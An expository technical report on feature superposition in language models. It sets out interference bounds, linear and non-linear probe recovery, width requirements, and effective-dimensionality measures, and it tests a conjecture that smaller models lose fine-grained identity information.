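# Measuring feature superposition with activation dimensionality and probe margins

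## Features, superposition and identity information

Feature superposition is when a neural network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. The term is used in interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes from its internal values. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its first full treatment and showed that small networks trained on artificial data learn to use superposition. It is still unclear how much language models do the same. If they do, a small model may have to pack its features more tightly than a large one, and one guess is that it would lose fine detail first. For example, it might still represent that a text is about some kitchen vessel, but no longer that the vessel is a teapot.

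### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called the activation or hidden state. The model's width, written $m$, is the number of coordinates in that vector, and ranges from a few hundred in the smallest language models to many thousands in the largest.

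Features are harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human would recognise, and any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They wrote with the last in mind, but admitted that it was slightly circular and advised against settling on a definition too early. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses interpretable properties of the data, such as the language of a text or the presence of a dog in a picture. This report uses what these definitions have in common. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, in the simplest account as a direction in activation space.

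Suppose there are $d$ features, and feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ on some input and the direction $w_i$. The activation is then a weighted sum of directions:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

The features with nonzero values on that input are its active features, and $k$ is their number. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work roughly like this. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". The hypothesis has limits. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports quantities that vary along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions. But a claim about particular features only needs those features to be linear.

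A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to predict a label from activations. It multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and picks the label from the sign of the total. The boundary between the labels is therefore flat, and an activation's signed distance from it is its probe margin. A successful probe shows that the information is present and linearly accessible, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues mention that even in suitable one-layer networks with random, untrained weights, a linear readout can approximate the logical AND of every pair of inputs.

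### What counts as superposition

A space with $m$ dimensions has at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If a model represents more than $m$ features as directions, some of those directions must overlap. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of any other active features whose directions overlap with its own, an error called interference.

Whether superposition helps a network depends on how often the features occur. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of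 a pentagon.

Overlap alone is cheap, of course. Anyone can draw a thousand arrows on a sheet of paper, and the harder question is whether anything can recover the values. The definition that Prieto and colleagues give, and that Shi and colleagues adopt for their survey, therefore has two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if:

- (interference) the direction of every feature in the set overlaps that of at least one other, so that $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle \neq 0$ for some $j \neq i$;
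- (recoverability) a single decoder $\psi$, meaning a rule that takes in the activation and returns estimates of the feature values, recovers every feature in the set to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f_i - \psi(h)_i)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]} \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon$$

An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect recovery, and an $R^2$ of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average value.

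Taken literally, these conditions also cover two overlapping features in a very large layer with many unused dimensions. The claim that matters for small models is stricter. It requires the layer to store more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions from which a stated kind of decoder can still read them.

The kind of decoder has to be stated because it affects how well features can be recovered. Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension, one pushing the number up and the other pushing it down. The best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Adding a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, makes recovery nearly perfect once the features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if some linear decoder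 meets the tolerance, and non-linearly superposed if only a non-linear one does. Linear decoders can perform much worse than non-linear ones. In tests with known features, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that linear probes got much worse as superposition increased, even when trained on the true feature values. A decoder that knew the true directions and solved for a sparse set of active features separately for each input still reached an accuracy of at least 0.97. A poor linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is missing.

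In a toy model, researchers can look up the feature directions. Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers have to guess which properties it represents and estimate their directions before checking either condition. Indirect signs are appealing largely because they don't require such a list.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

In this literature, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer whose architecture makes the coordinates special, usually because a non-linear function acts on each one separately. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Such neurons seem to be common. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for about 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them. Superposition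 would produce polysemantic neurons because it involves more features than neurons, but the presence of polysemantic neurons does not imply superposition.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, as a layer with two neurons shows. If the layer stores the features "French" and "dog" along the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, each neuron carries one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. A French text now raises both neurons, and a text about a dog lowers the first and raises the second, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the inner product of the two directions is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, so projecting the activation onto $(0.71, 0.71)$ returns the value of "French" exactly, with no interference from "dog". There is no superposition because the two features are at right angles in two dimensions. A third feature in the same plane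 would create superposition, because its direction could not be at right angles to both of the others.

The rotation case also arises in practice. Much work on language models studies the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and the coordinates of this vector have no special status. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) argues that one should expect mixed responses in such a space even without superposition.

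Other causes can produce the same appearance. Training may settle on a solution that is good enough and happens to mix features, or the model may use one neuron for a blend of two features that usually occur together. Mixing can also be part of the computation itself. A network can approximate the product $xy$ from the squares of $x + y$ and $x - y$, so its neurons respond to both inputs even though the problem has only two dimensions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* also lists features that a network represents non-linearly and, as a more far-fetched possibility, memorised codes that work like a lookup table and contain nothing worth calling a feature. Shi and colleagues add work by Lecomte and colleagues on "incidental" polysemanticity, in which the layer has at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights tie several features to one neuron, and a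 training penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there.

In language, word form is another confound. A neuron that is active for both the river bank and the savings bank may just be responding to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes most of the neurons that two senses share to word form, leaving only a small remainder that superposition could explain. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a trained model.

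### A teapot, or some kitchen vessel

Identity information specifies which individual item a text means, as opposed to the item's category. Suppose a model reads a description of an object for brewing and pouring tea. If its activation carries identity information, a decoder can identify the object as a teapot. If the activation carries only category information, a decoder can identify the object as a kitchen vessel but can do no better than chance at choosing between a teapot and a saucepan. "Teapot" is also a category, so what counts as identity depends on which items someone wants to tell apart. If the word "teapot" appears in the text, it is a confound, because a probe can succeed by detecting the word alone.

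A simple model of the situation splits an item's activation into two parts:

$$h_{\text{teapot}} = c_{\text{vessel}} + a\, u_{\text{teapot}}$$

Here $c$ is the category component shared by all kitchen vessels, and $u$ is the component for an individual vessel. Both are unit vectors, and they are perpendicular. The number $a$ scales $u$. Setting $a < 1$ means the category component moves the activation further than the individual component does.

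Identity is more vulnerable to noise than category because items in the same category lie closer together. If category components have length 1, item components have length $a$, and all of them are at right angles, two items in the same category lie $a\sqrt{2}$ apart, while two items in different categories lie $\sqrt{2 + 2a^2}$ apart. For $a = 0.5$, these distances are 0.71 and 1.58. As noise increases, a teapot becomes hard to distinguish from a saucepan well before it becomes hard to distinguish from a thunderstorm.

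*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) builds on the same geometry and credits the idea behind it to Park and colleagues. Making a concept more specific should leave the coarser concept undisturbed, so the difference between child and parent should be at right angles to the parent. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) found roughly this pattern in vision and language models, which suggests the split is fairly realistic. They represented each concept by its centroid, the mean activation over its members, and took the hierarchy from WordNet, a database that sorts words by kind. The difference between a child such as "dog" and a parent such as "mammal" had a cosine near zero with the parent, while the child and parent had a cosine of about 0.72. Siblings' differences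 from their parent pointed somewhat away from each other, with a cosine of about −0.30.

Some of this regularity may be a result of averaging. If a parent vector is the plain average of its children's vectors, their differences from it are orthogonal to it on average, whatever the model has learned. The sibling figure has a similar problem. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves that if $K$ vectors have equal lengths after their mean is subtracted, their average pairwise cosine is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.33 for four siblings. Averaging doesn't fully explain the right angles, since *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) found them for true parents but not for shuffled ones. But the same pattern appeared in vectors fitted only to word co-occurrence. The geometry is therefore a fair description but poor evidence that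 a model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

The size of $a$ is less certain. If the difference is at right angles to the parent, a cosine of 0.72 implies an $a$ of about 0.96, and even that may be too low, because a mean shared by all activations would inflate the cosine. Abrahao divided the variance of activations in 14 language models among ten broad categories of next token, the identity of the token within its category, and the context around it. The square root of the ratio of the identity share to the category share gives a second estimate of $a$, which is between roughly 0.8 and 1.1 in every model except GPT-2 XL, whose centroids are nearly collinear. But the ten categories are very coarse, and "kitchen vessel" is much narrower than any of them. Narrower categories would move variance from the identity share to the category share, which would lower $a$. An $a$ below 1 is therefore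 only a reasonable working assumption for teapots.

Abrahao's division also shows that the two-part model leaves out context, which accounted for 79% to 91% of the variance in the same 13 models. Activations for "teapot" spread widely around their centroid, and a probe has to detect the small individual component within that spread.

### The conjecture

Small and large language models learn from much the same kind of text, with the same stock of properties worth representing, and the small ones usually have fewer dimensions to put them in. If they respond by overlapping their features more, the weak individual components should be the first to become unreadable. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, offers a capacity explanation of this kind for a difference between two small models, and labels it an untested conjecture. Put in terms of things one can measure, the conjecture is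 that identity becomes harder to read in smaller models because

1. their activations occupy fewer effective dimensions, that is, fewer directions carry the variance, or
2. the margins of identity probes shrink, so that activations for "teapot" lie closer to the boundary with "saucepan".

Neither sign alone would establish superposition. Effective dimensionality cannot exceed the model's width, so a narrow model may well score lower even if all its features are orthogonal. A few strong directions can also lower the score without changing how many features the model stores. Margins can shrink because $a$ is smaller. The small model may never have learned what distinguishes a teapot from a saucepan, or it may have dropped the distinction, as the toy network dropped three of its five features. Margins can also shrink because the model produces shorter vectors throughout. Overlap is not always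 harmful, either. Prieto and colleagues showed that when features tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, the interference between them can help a decoder recover both. Superposition concerns how many features there are, whether their directions overlap and whether a decoder can recover them. Effective dimensionality measures none of these, and a probe margin is evidence only about whether one linear decoder can recover a feature.

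## How superposition adds noise to what can be read out

Whether overlap would prevent a small model's teapot feature from being read out depends on how large the interference is. We can calculate the interference in a few lines if the feature directions are random. Trained networks don't arrange their features at random, but the random case is a useful baseline.

### The size of the interference

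Suppose every feature direction has length 1. The simplest way to read feature $i$ is to take the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction:

$$\langle w_i, h \rangle = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle$$

The first term is the desired value, and the sum is the interference. This calculation omits a third term that Shi and colleagues include for anything in the activation that isn't a feature.

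The squared overlaps between a unit vector and $m$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average $1/m$. A random direction is no more likely to point one way than another, so its squared overlap with $w_i$ also averages $1/m$. Overlaps are negative as often as positive, which means that they partly cancel and only their variances add up. If $k$ other features are active, each with the value 1, the interference has a variance of $k/m$ and a standard deviation of

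$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{k/m}$$

With 50 active features and a signal of 1, the noise is 0.31 at a width of 512 and 0.11 at a width of 4096.

The total number of features, $d$, doesn't appear in this formula. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) use a more general version that includes it in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*. They replace $1/m$ with $(d-m)/(m(d-1))$, the smallest mean squared overlap that $d$ unit vectors can have, and multiply by the mean squared value of an active feature. When $d$ is much larger than $m$, the replacement is almost exactly $1/m$, so even a perfect arrangement is hardly less noisy than a random one. When $d = 2m$, it is about half of $1/m$. Going from twice as many features as dimensions to a thousand times as many therefore raises the noise by only about 40%, if the features are arranged as well as possible and the model doesn't activate more of them at once.

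The interference is a fixed number for any one input, so "noise" is a slightly loose term for it. It behaves like noise because the other active features change from text to text. If every text about a teapot also activated the same 50 other features, the interference would be constant, and a probe could subtract it.

### Teapots, saucepans and thunderstorms

Two items from one category, whose individual components have size $a = 0.3$, lie $a\sqrt{2} = 0.42$ apart. A probe with its boundary halfway between them makes a mistake when noise moves an item more than 0.21 toward the other. For two categories, with components of size 1, the distance to the boundary is 0.71. Dividing these distances by $\sigma$ gives them in units of noise. The error rates in brackets assume Gaussian noise.

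| Distinction | Half the distance | Width 512 | Width 4096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot or saucepan | 0.21 | 0.7 (25% errors) | 1.9 (3% errors) |
| Kitchen vessel or weather event | 0.71 | 2.3 (1% errors) | 6.4 (under one in a billion) |

In the narrow layer, a probe can still tell vessels from weather almost every time, but it misidentifies a quarter of the teapots and saucepans. The conjecture predicts this pattern, because the noise is the same for both distinctions but the signal for identity is smaller.

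The general formula for the distance in noise units is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma} = a\sqrt{\frac{m}{2k}}$$

and it shows how many other ways there are to get the same result. At a width of 4096, reducing $a$ from 0.3 to 0.11 also gives 0.7 noise units, with no change at all in the number of features or their overlap. So does raising the number of active features from 50 to 400. Nobody has handed us $k$ for a real model, and a larger model may well activate more features on the same text, which would cancel some of the benefit of its width. The figure of 50 is only an illustration.

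Identity tasks also tend to offer more wrong answers than category tasks. Suppose a decoder has to pick the teapot out of 100 kitchen vessels by choosing the vessel whose direction gives the highest reading. With $a = 0.3$, it would succeed about 58% of the time at a width of 4096 and about 8% at a width of 512, compared with 1% by guessing. Picking the right category out of ten would still work about 93% of the time at a width of 512. A difference between identity and category scores can therefore reflect both the size of the signal and the number of alternatives, unless the experimenter keeps the number of alternatives fixed.

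### A better decoder

The crudest way to read a feature is along its own direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "happy" has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. Reading "cat" along its own direction picks up 0.6 of "happy". But a probe that uses the vector $(1, -0.75)$ reads "cat" perfectly, because its inner product is 1 with the "cat" direction and 0 with the "happy" direction. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use a similar pair in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* to make the general point that two features can overlap and still be perfectly readable. For a feature to be readable, its probe should be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features.

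With more features than dimensions, no set of linear probes can avoid interference for every feature. If the feature directions are spread evenly and the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, interference comes equally from all directions, so tilting a probe away from its feature's direction doesn't improve the readout. A result given by Shi and colleagues implies that, for $d$ features in $m$ dimensions, the best linear decoder then explains on average at most $m/d$ of each feature's variance. Their case of two features in one dimension is the smallest example, with a linear decoder limited to an $R^2$ of one half.

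Features can be detected reliably even when the linear $R^2$ is low. With 100,000 features, 50 of them active at a time, in a layer of width 4096, the average linear $R^2$ can be at most about 4%. But the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.11, so a rule that calls a feature present whenever its reading exceeds 0.5 would go wrong only when the noise exceeds 4.5 standard deviations. On a typical input, it would raise about 0.3 false alarms across all 100,000 features. The $R^2$ is low because each feature is absent from 99.95% of inputs, and small errors on all of those inputs add up to more than the feature's own tiny variance. The threshold removes these small errors, but it is not enough if the layer is too narrow. At a width of 512, the same rule would raise about 5,500 false alarms on an input with only 50 active features.

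A ReLU works for much the same reason. In the two-feature example, a decoder with a ReLU is wrong only when both features are active. If each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, this happens on a fraction $p^2$ of inputs, and the decoder reaches

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 0.89 for $p = 0.1$ and 0.99 for $p = 0.01$.

Superposition can lose information that no decoder can recover. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. A ReLU decoder perfectly recovers any one of them that is active alone. When all three are equally active, their vectors add up to zero, which is also the activation for an input with no features, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

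### How wide a layer has to be

Theorists have given two seemingly contradictory answers for how fast the width must grow with the number of active features when the decoder is linear.

Garg and colleagues require one linear decoder to read all $d$ features to within an error $\varepsilon$ on every input that has at most $k$ active features with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of order $k^2 \log d$ is enough and that a width of order $(k^2/\log k)\log(d/k)$ is necessary, so the required width grows nearly quadratically in $k$.

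The $k^2$ factor comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all $k$ active features has the same sign. To keep the total below $\varepsilon$ in that case, each overlap has to be below $\varepsilon/k$. Overlaps shrink like $1/\sqrt{m}$, so making them $k$ times smaller takes $k^2$ times as many dimensions. One can't do much better, because if the layer is too narrow, some probe must overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$ in magnitude with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, and an input that activates exactly $k$ features whose overlaps share a sign shifts the reading by more than $\varepsilon$.

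Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gets a width that is only linear in $k$. Leaving aside any noise from other sources, the condition is

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. Here the set of active features is fixed in advance, the directions are random unit vectors, and the feature values don't depend on the directions. Under those assumptions, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, so the interference grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. The guarantee holds with high probability for any one set of active features, but not for all sets at once. Some unlucky set may still fail, and the quadratic result is about that set.

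The two answers differ greatly in practice. For 100,000 features, 50 of them active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's condition gives a width of about 6,700. The random construction that Garg and colleagues use for their guarantee would need about 550,000 dimensions. That is more than the number of features, so each feature could have its own dimension and superposition would be unnecessary. The proof by Garg and colleagues that a nearly quadratic width is necessary doesn't apply here, since for these values of $k$ and $\varepsilon$ it requires at least 2.5 million features.

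For ordinary text, the high-probability result seems closer to the truth, because the sentences aren't chosen to maximize interference. But it assumes that feature directions are independent of which features are active, and this fails in a trained model because training sets the directions in response to which features occur together. Vompa's simulations, with 2 to 24 active features and widths from 64 to 512, also draw the directions at random, so they test the formula but not this assumption.

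With a non-linear decoder, a width of order $k \log(d/k)$ is enough to recover every set of $k$ active features exactly, provided the directions are suitable. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the problem of recovering a sparse list of numbers from a few measurements. The decoder has to search for the sparsest combination of features that could produce the activation. A single ReLU doesn't do this, and Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe does not significantly relax their limit. This is consistent with the two-feature example, where the ReLU does well on average but fails on the input that activates both features. Vompa points out that transformers, the architecture behind current language models, can in principle carry out a multi-step search of this kind. If they do, a model could use features that no linear probe can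 read.

### Features that occur together

Real features are correlated, and overlap between features that tend to occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", can be useful. Prieto and colleagues work out when. Suppose the feature values vary along no more than $m$ independent directions, even though there are more than $m$ features. Then a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, can recover them all perfectly. The interference on feature $i$ becomes

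$$\sum_{j \neq i} f_j \langle w_i, w_j \rangle = (1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)\, f_i$$

once each feature is measured from its average. The interference is proportional to the signal. If $\lVert w_i \rVert^2$ is 0.4, then 40% of the reading comes from the feature itself and its companions supply the other 60%.

To test whether non-linear networks let correlated features support one another, Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders to store which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. At a width of 200, the learned directions clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned when training included weight decay, which penalises large weights. Filtering out interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the squared weights add up to about $d$. Weight decay favours letting correlated features support one another because this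 reduces the sum to $m$.

Tight bottlenecks and weight decay are both relevant to small language models, but it isn't clear that they help identify individual items. Teapots and saucepans appear in similar texts. If a narrow model therefore places their directions close together, "kitchen vessel" becomes easier to read, but the difference between the two items shrinks. In the terms used above, the bottleneck would lower $a$ as well as raise the noise. Constructive interference also depends on features appearing in their usual combinations. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where the familiar associations don't help determine the month.

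### Features that drop out

A narrow model may also leave out rare features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy autoencoders with widths from 10 to 100 on 1,000 features of unequal frequency, and used weight decay to control how many features each one represented. With strong weight decay, a model represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, favouring the most frequent, and ignored the rest. They call this weak superposition. With weak or negative weight decay, which pushes the vectors towards length 1, a model represented nearly all the features along overlapping directions, which they call strong superposition.

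The two regimes lose information differently as the width $m$ shrinks. In weak superposition, the error is the total frequency of the ignored features, so it depends on how many rare features there are. In strong superposition, the error comes from overlaps between features and scales as $1/m$ for a wide range of frequency distributions, though not for very uneven ones.

Guo and colleagues found that changing width alone can move a toy model from one kind of loss to the other. They used 10,000 equally frequent features, with 50 active on average. At small widths, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors close to zero, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. As the width grew, the model represented more features, until it represented all of them at a critical width that grows roughly like $k \log(d/k)$. Below that width, it still represented more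 features than it had dimensions, so a model can omit some features while superposing others. This differs from ideal weak superposition, in which the represented features don't overlap.

When the frequencies were unequal, the more frequent features tended to get vectors first. Every text about a teapot is also about a kitchen vessel, so the teapot's identity feature can never be more common than the kitchen-vessel feature. A small model could therefore fail to store the identity feature at all, even without noise. Comparing decoders is a natural way to distinguish omission from interference, because a better decoder may recover a feature that interference has obscured, but no decoder can recover one that the model never stored.

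### Overlaps in trained language models

Liu and colleagues also looked for strong superposition in four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), ranging from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the corresponding row of the language-model head, the final matrix that turns an activation into a score for every next token. They scaled each row to length 1 and computed the overlap between every pair. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$ as the models' width $m$ increased.

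This agrees with the calculation at the start of the section, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The vectors for more than 50,000 tokens must overlap in a few thousand dimensions, whatever the model has learned. Random vectors would also have a mean squared overlap of about $1/m$, so a freshly initialised matrix could give the same result.

The measurements of loss are more informative. Liu and colleagues evaluated the models on four collections of text and fitted the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, with the formula

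$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ can differ between datasets and model families. The fitted exponent was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, which means that doubling the width removes almost half of the part of the loss that depends on it. Token frequencies in the same kinds of text fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. In the toy model, weak superposition with such frequencies would give an exponent near 0, and strong superposition would give one near 1. The observed value is clearly on the side of strong superposition.

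But larger models also have more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in those layers rather than from representation. They argue that the exponent could still be near 1 if the two contributions were similar in size and fell at similar rates, which makes the exponent less specific to interference. Shi and colleagues likewise accept that the match supports one interpretation of the language-model head, but not that it identifies what drives the loss throughout the network. The head also has one row for each token, while a model that reads a description of a teapot without the word "teapot" has to represent the object's identity in earlier layers. Liu and colleagues didn't measure overlaps between features in those layers, which would first require finding the features.

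## Effective dimensionality: how it is computed and what it registers

Effective dimensionality measures how many directions carry the variance of a set of activations. Researchers can compute it without knowing any feature directions, but different methods can give very different values.

### From activations to a spectrum

A researcher first chooses a set of texts, a layer and a token position. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, use the last token of each text. In the models they study, a token's activation can depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token's can reflect the whole text. The result depends heavily on the layer. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained 12-layer models with a width of 768 and found an effective dimensionality of about 10 in the middle layers and 70 or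 more in the last.

Running the model on $n$ texts gives a table with $n$ rows, one for each activation, and $m$ columns. The remaining steps are:

1. Subtract each column's mean from that column, which gives the centred table $X$. Language-model activations tend to have a large mean, and without this step it would look like a strong direction of variation.
2. Compute the covariance matrix $C = X^\top X / n$, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together.
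3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ of $C$. Each is the variance of the activations along one of $m$ perpendicular directions, and together they add up to the total variance.

The list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. A cigar-shaped cloud of activations has one large eigenvalue and many small ones, while a round cloud has equal eigenvalues.

### Summarising the spectrum

The participation ratio (PR) is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

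$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If five eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the PR is 5. If all $m$ are equal, it is $m$.

The effective rank uses entropy instead. With $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ for the share of variance along direction $i$, it is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

A cruder option is to sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and count how many it takes to reach 90% of the total variance.

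The table compares two spectra with the same total variance. One has an eigenvalue of 20 followed by twenty eigenvalues of 1, and the other has five eigenvalues of 8.

| Measure | One 20 and twenty 1s | Five 8s |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 3.8 | 5 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 8.9 | 5 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 18.6 | 5 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 17 | 5 |

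The spectrum with one strong direction has fewer dimensions than the even one by PR, but more by every other measure. PR differs because its denominator sums the squared eigenvalues, and the large eigenvalue contributes 400 of the total 420. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) calls PR a "hard" rank, which is sensitive to dominant peaks, and the entropy measure a "soft" one, which responds to the tail. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that PR can never exceed the effective rank computed from the same eigenvalues. The two are equal when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

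The table has two rows for effective rank because researchers use the name for different quantities. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) applies the entropy formula to the singular values of the centred data, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the spectrum more even, which doubles the effective rank here. RankMe, a related statistic, also uses singular values but in its original form skips the centring. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) warns that some diagnostic code silently substitutes one statistic for another.

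Counting components also has a weakness, because the result depends on the chosen variance threshold. For the spectrum with one strong direction, it takes 1 component to reach 50% of the variance, 17 to reach 90% and all 21 to reach 99%.

### Curved sets of activations

All of these measures are linear, meaning they count straight directions. If the activations lie along a single curve that winds through all 512 dimensions of a layer, the PR could be in the hundreds. The nonlinear intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, is 1 in this case because one number is enough to specify a position on the curve.

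The most common estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is roughly constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. In $I$ dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the $I$-th power of its radius, so

$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > x\right) = x^{-I}$$

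The second neighbour is more than 10% farther away than the first about 83% of the time in two dimensions and about 15% of the time in 20 dimensions. TwoNN picks the dimension $I$ that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

Linear and nonlinear measures of dimensionality can give different values for the same activations, and can even change in opposite directions. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, applied both kinds to activations on sentences from an artificial grammar. The nonlinear measure, TwoNN, gave a dimension of around ten, while the linear measure, the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance, was in the thousands in the larger models. When they shuffled the words of each sentence, the linear count rose and the TwoNN dimension fell sharply.

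TwoNN also depends on scale. Very close neighbours may differ only by noise, which fills every dimension. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) found that TwoNN substantially overestimated the dimension of noisy synthetic data. Cheng and colleagues use an extension called GRIDE, which compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours, and look for a range of $k$ over which the estimate is stable. (This $k$ counts neighbours, not active features.) *Less is More* (2025), which applies TwoNN within small neighbourhoods, lists the number of texts and tokens sampled and the neighbourhood size as other settings that matter. It also removes duplicate activations, whose nearest neighbours would be at distance zero.

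The linear measures are more relevant to the conjecture about small models, because interference in a linear probe depends on the variance along the probe's direction. That variance has little to do with whether the activations lie on a curved surface.

### What superposition does to the participation ratio

Suppose a layer stores $d$ independent features along random directions of length 1, and each feature has a variance of 1. The total variance is then $d$, so the PR's numerator is $d^2$. The denominator, the sum of the squared eigenvalues, equals the sum of the squared overlaps over all pairs of features:

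$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = \sum_{i,j} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle^2 \approx d + \frac{d(d-1)}{m}$$

Each feature overlaps completely with itself, which contributes the $d$. The other $d(d-1)$ pairs contribute $1/m$ each on average, as in the calculation of interference. When $d$ is large, this gives

$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{m}{1 + m/d}$$

For a synthetic model of the same kind, Chun and colleagues give a formula that reduces to this one when the number of samples is unlimited.

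| Features stored at a width of 512 | PR |
|---|---|
| 100 | 84 |
| 2,000 | 408 |
| 20,000 | 499 |
| 100,000 | 509 |

PR counts features reasonably well when there are far fewer features than dimensions, but it levels off at the layer's width as the number of features grows. A layer with 512 equally strong, orthogonal features has a PR of 512 and no superposition. A layer with 20,000 superposed features has a PR only 3% lower. If training had spread those 20,000 directions perfectly evenly, both layers would have a PR of exactly 512.

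The number of active features, $k$, doesn't appear in the formula either. If every feature is active four times as often, the noise in a feature readout roughly doubles, but the PR doesn't change because the variance grows by the same factor in every direction.

Unequal features are another matter. If feature $i$ has variance $s_i$, the formula still holds with $d$ replaced by an effective number of features:

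$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

Suppose one of the 20,000 features has as much variance as all the others combined. Then $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 4 and the PR is roughly 4, although the layer still stores 20,000 features in 512 dimensions. Correlations also lower the PR. If feature values vary along only 50 independent directions, as they might when features such as "December" and "Christmas" occur together, the PR cannot exceed 50. A PR far below the width is therefore a sign of few, unequal or correlated features. Superposition of many independent, equally strong features would raise the PR towards the width.

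This complicates comparisons across widths. With 2,000 features, the formula gives a PR of 408 at a width of 512 and 1,344 at a width of 4,096. The narrow layer has the lower PR, as the conjecture predicts, but its PR is 80% of its width, compared with 33% for the wide layer. Several researchers report effective dimensionality as a fraction of width, which gives the more crowded layer the higher value.

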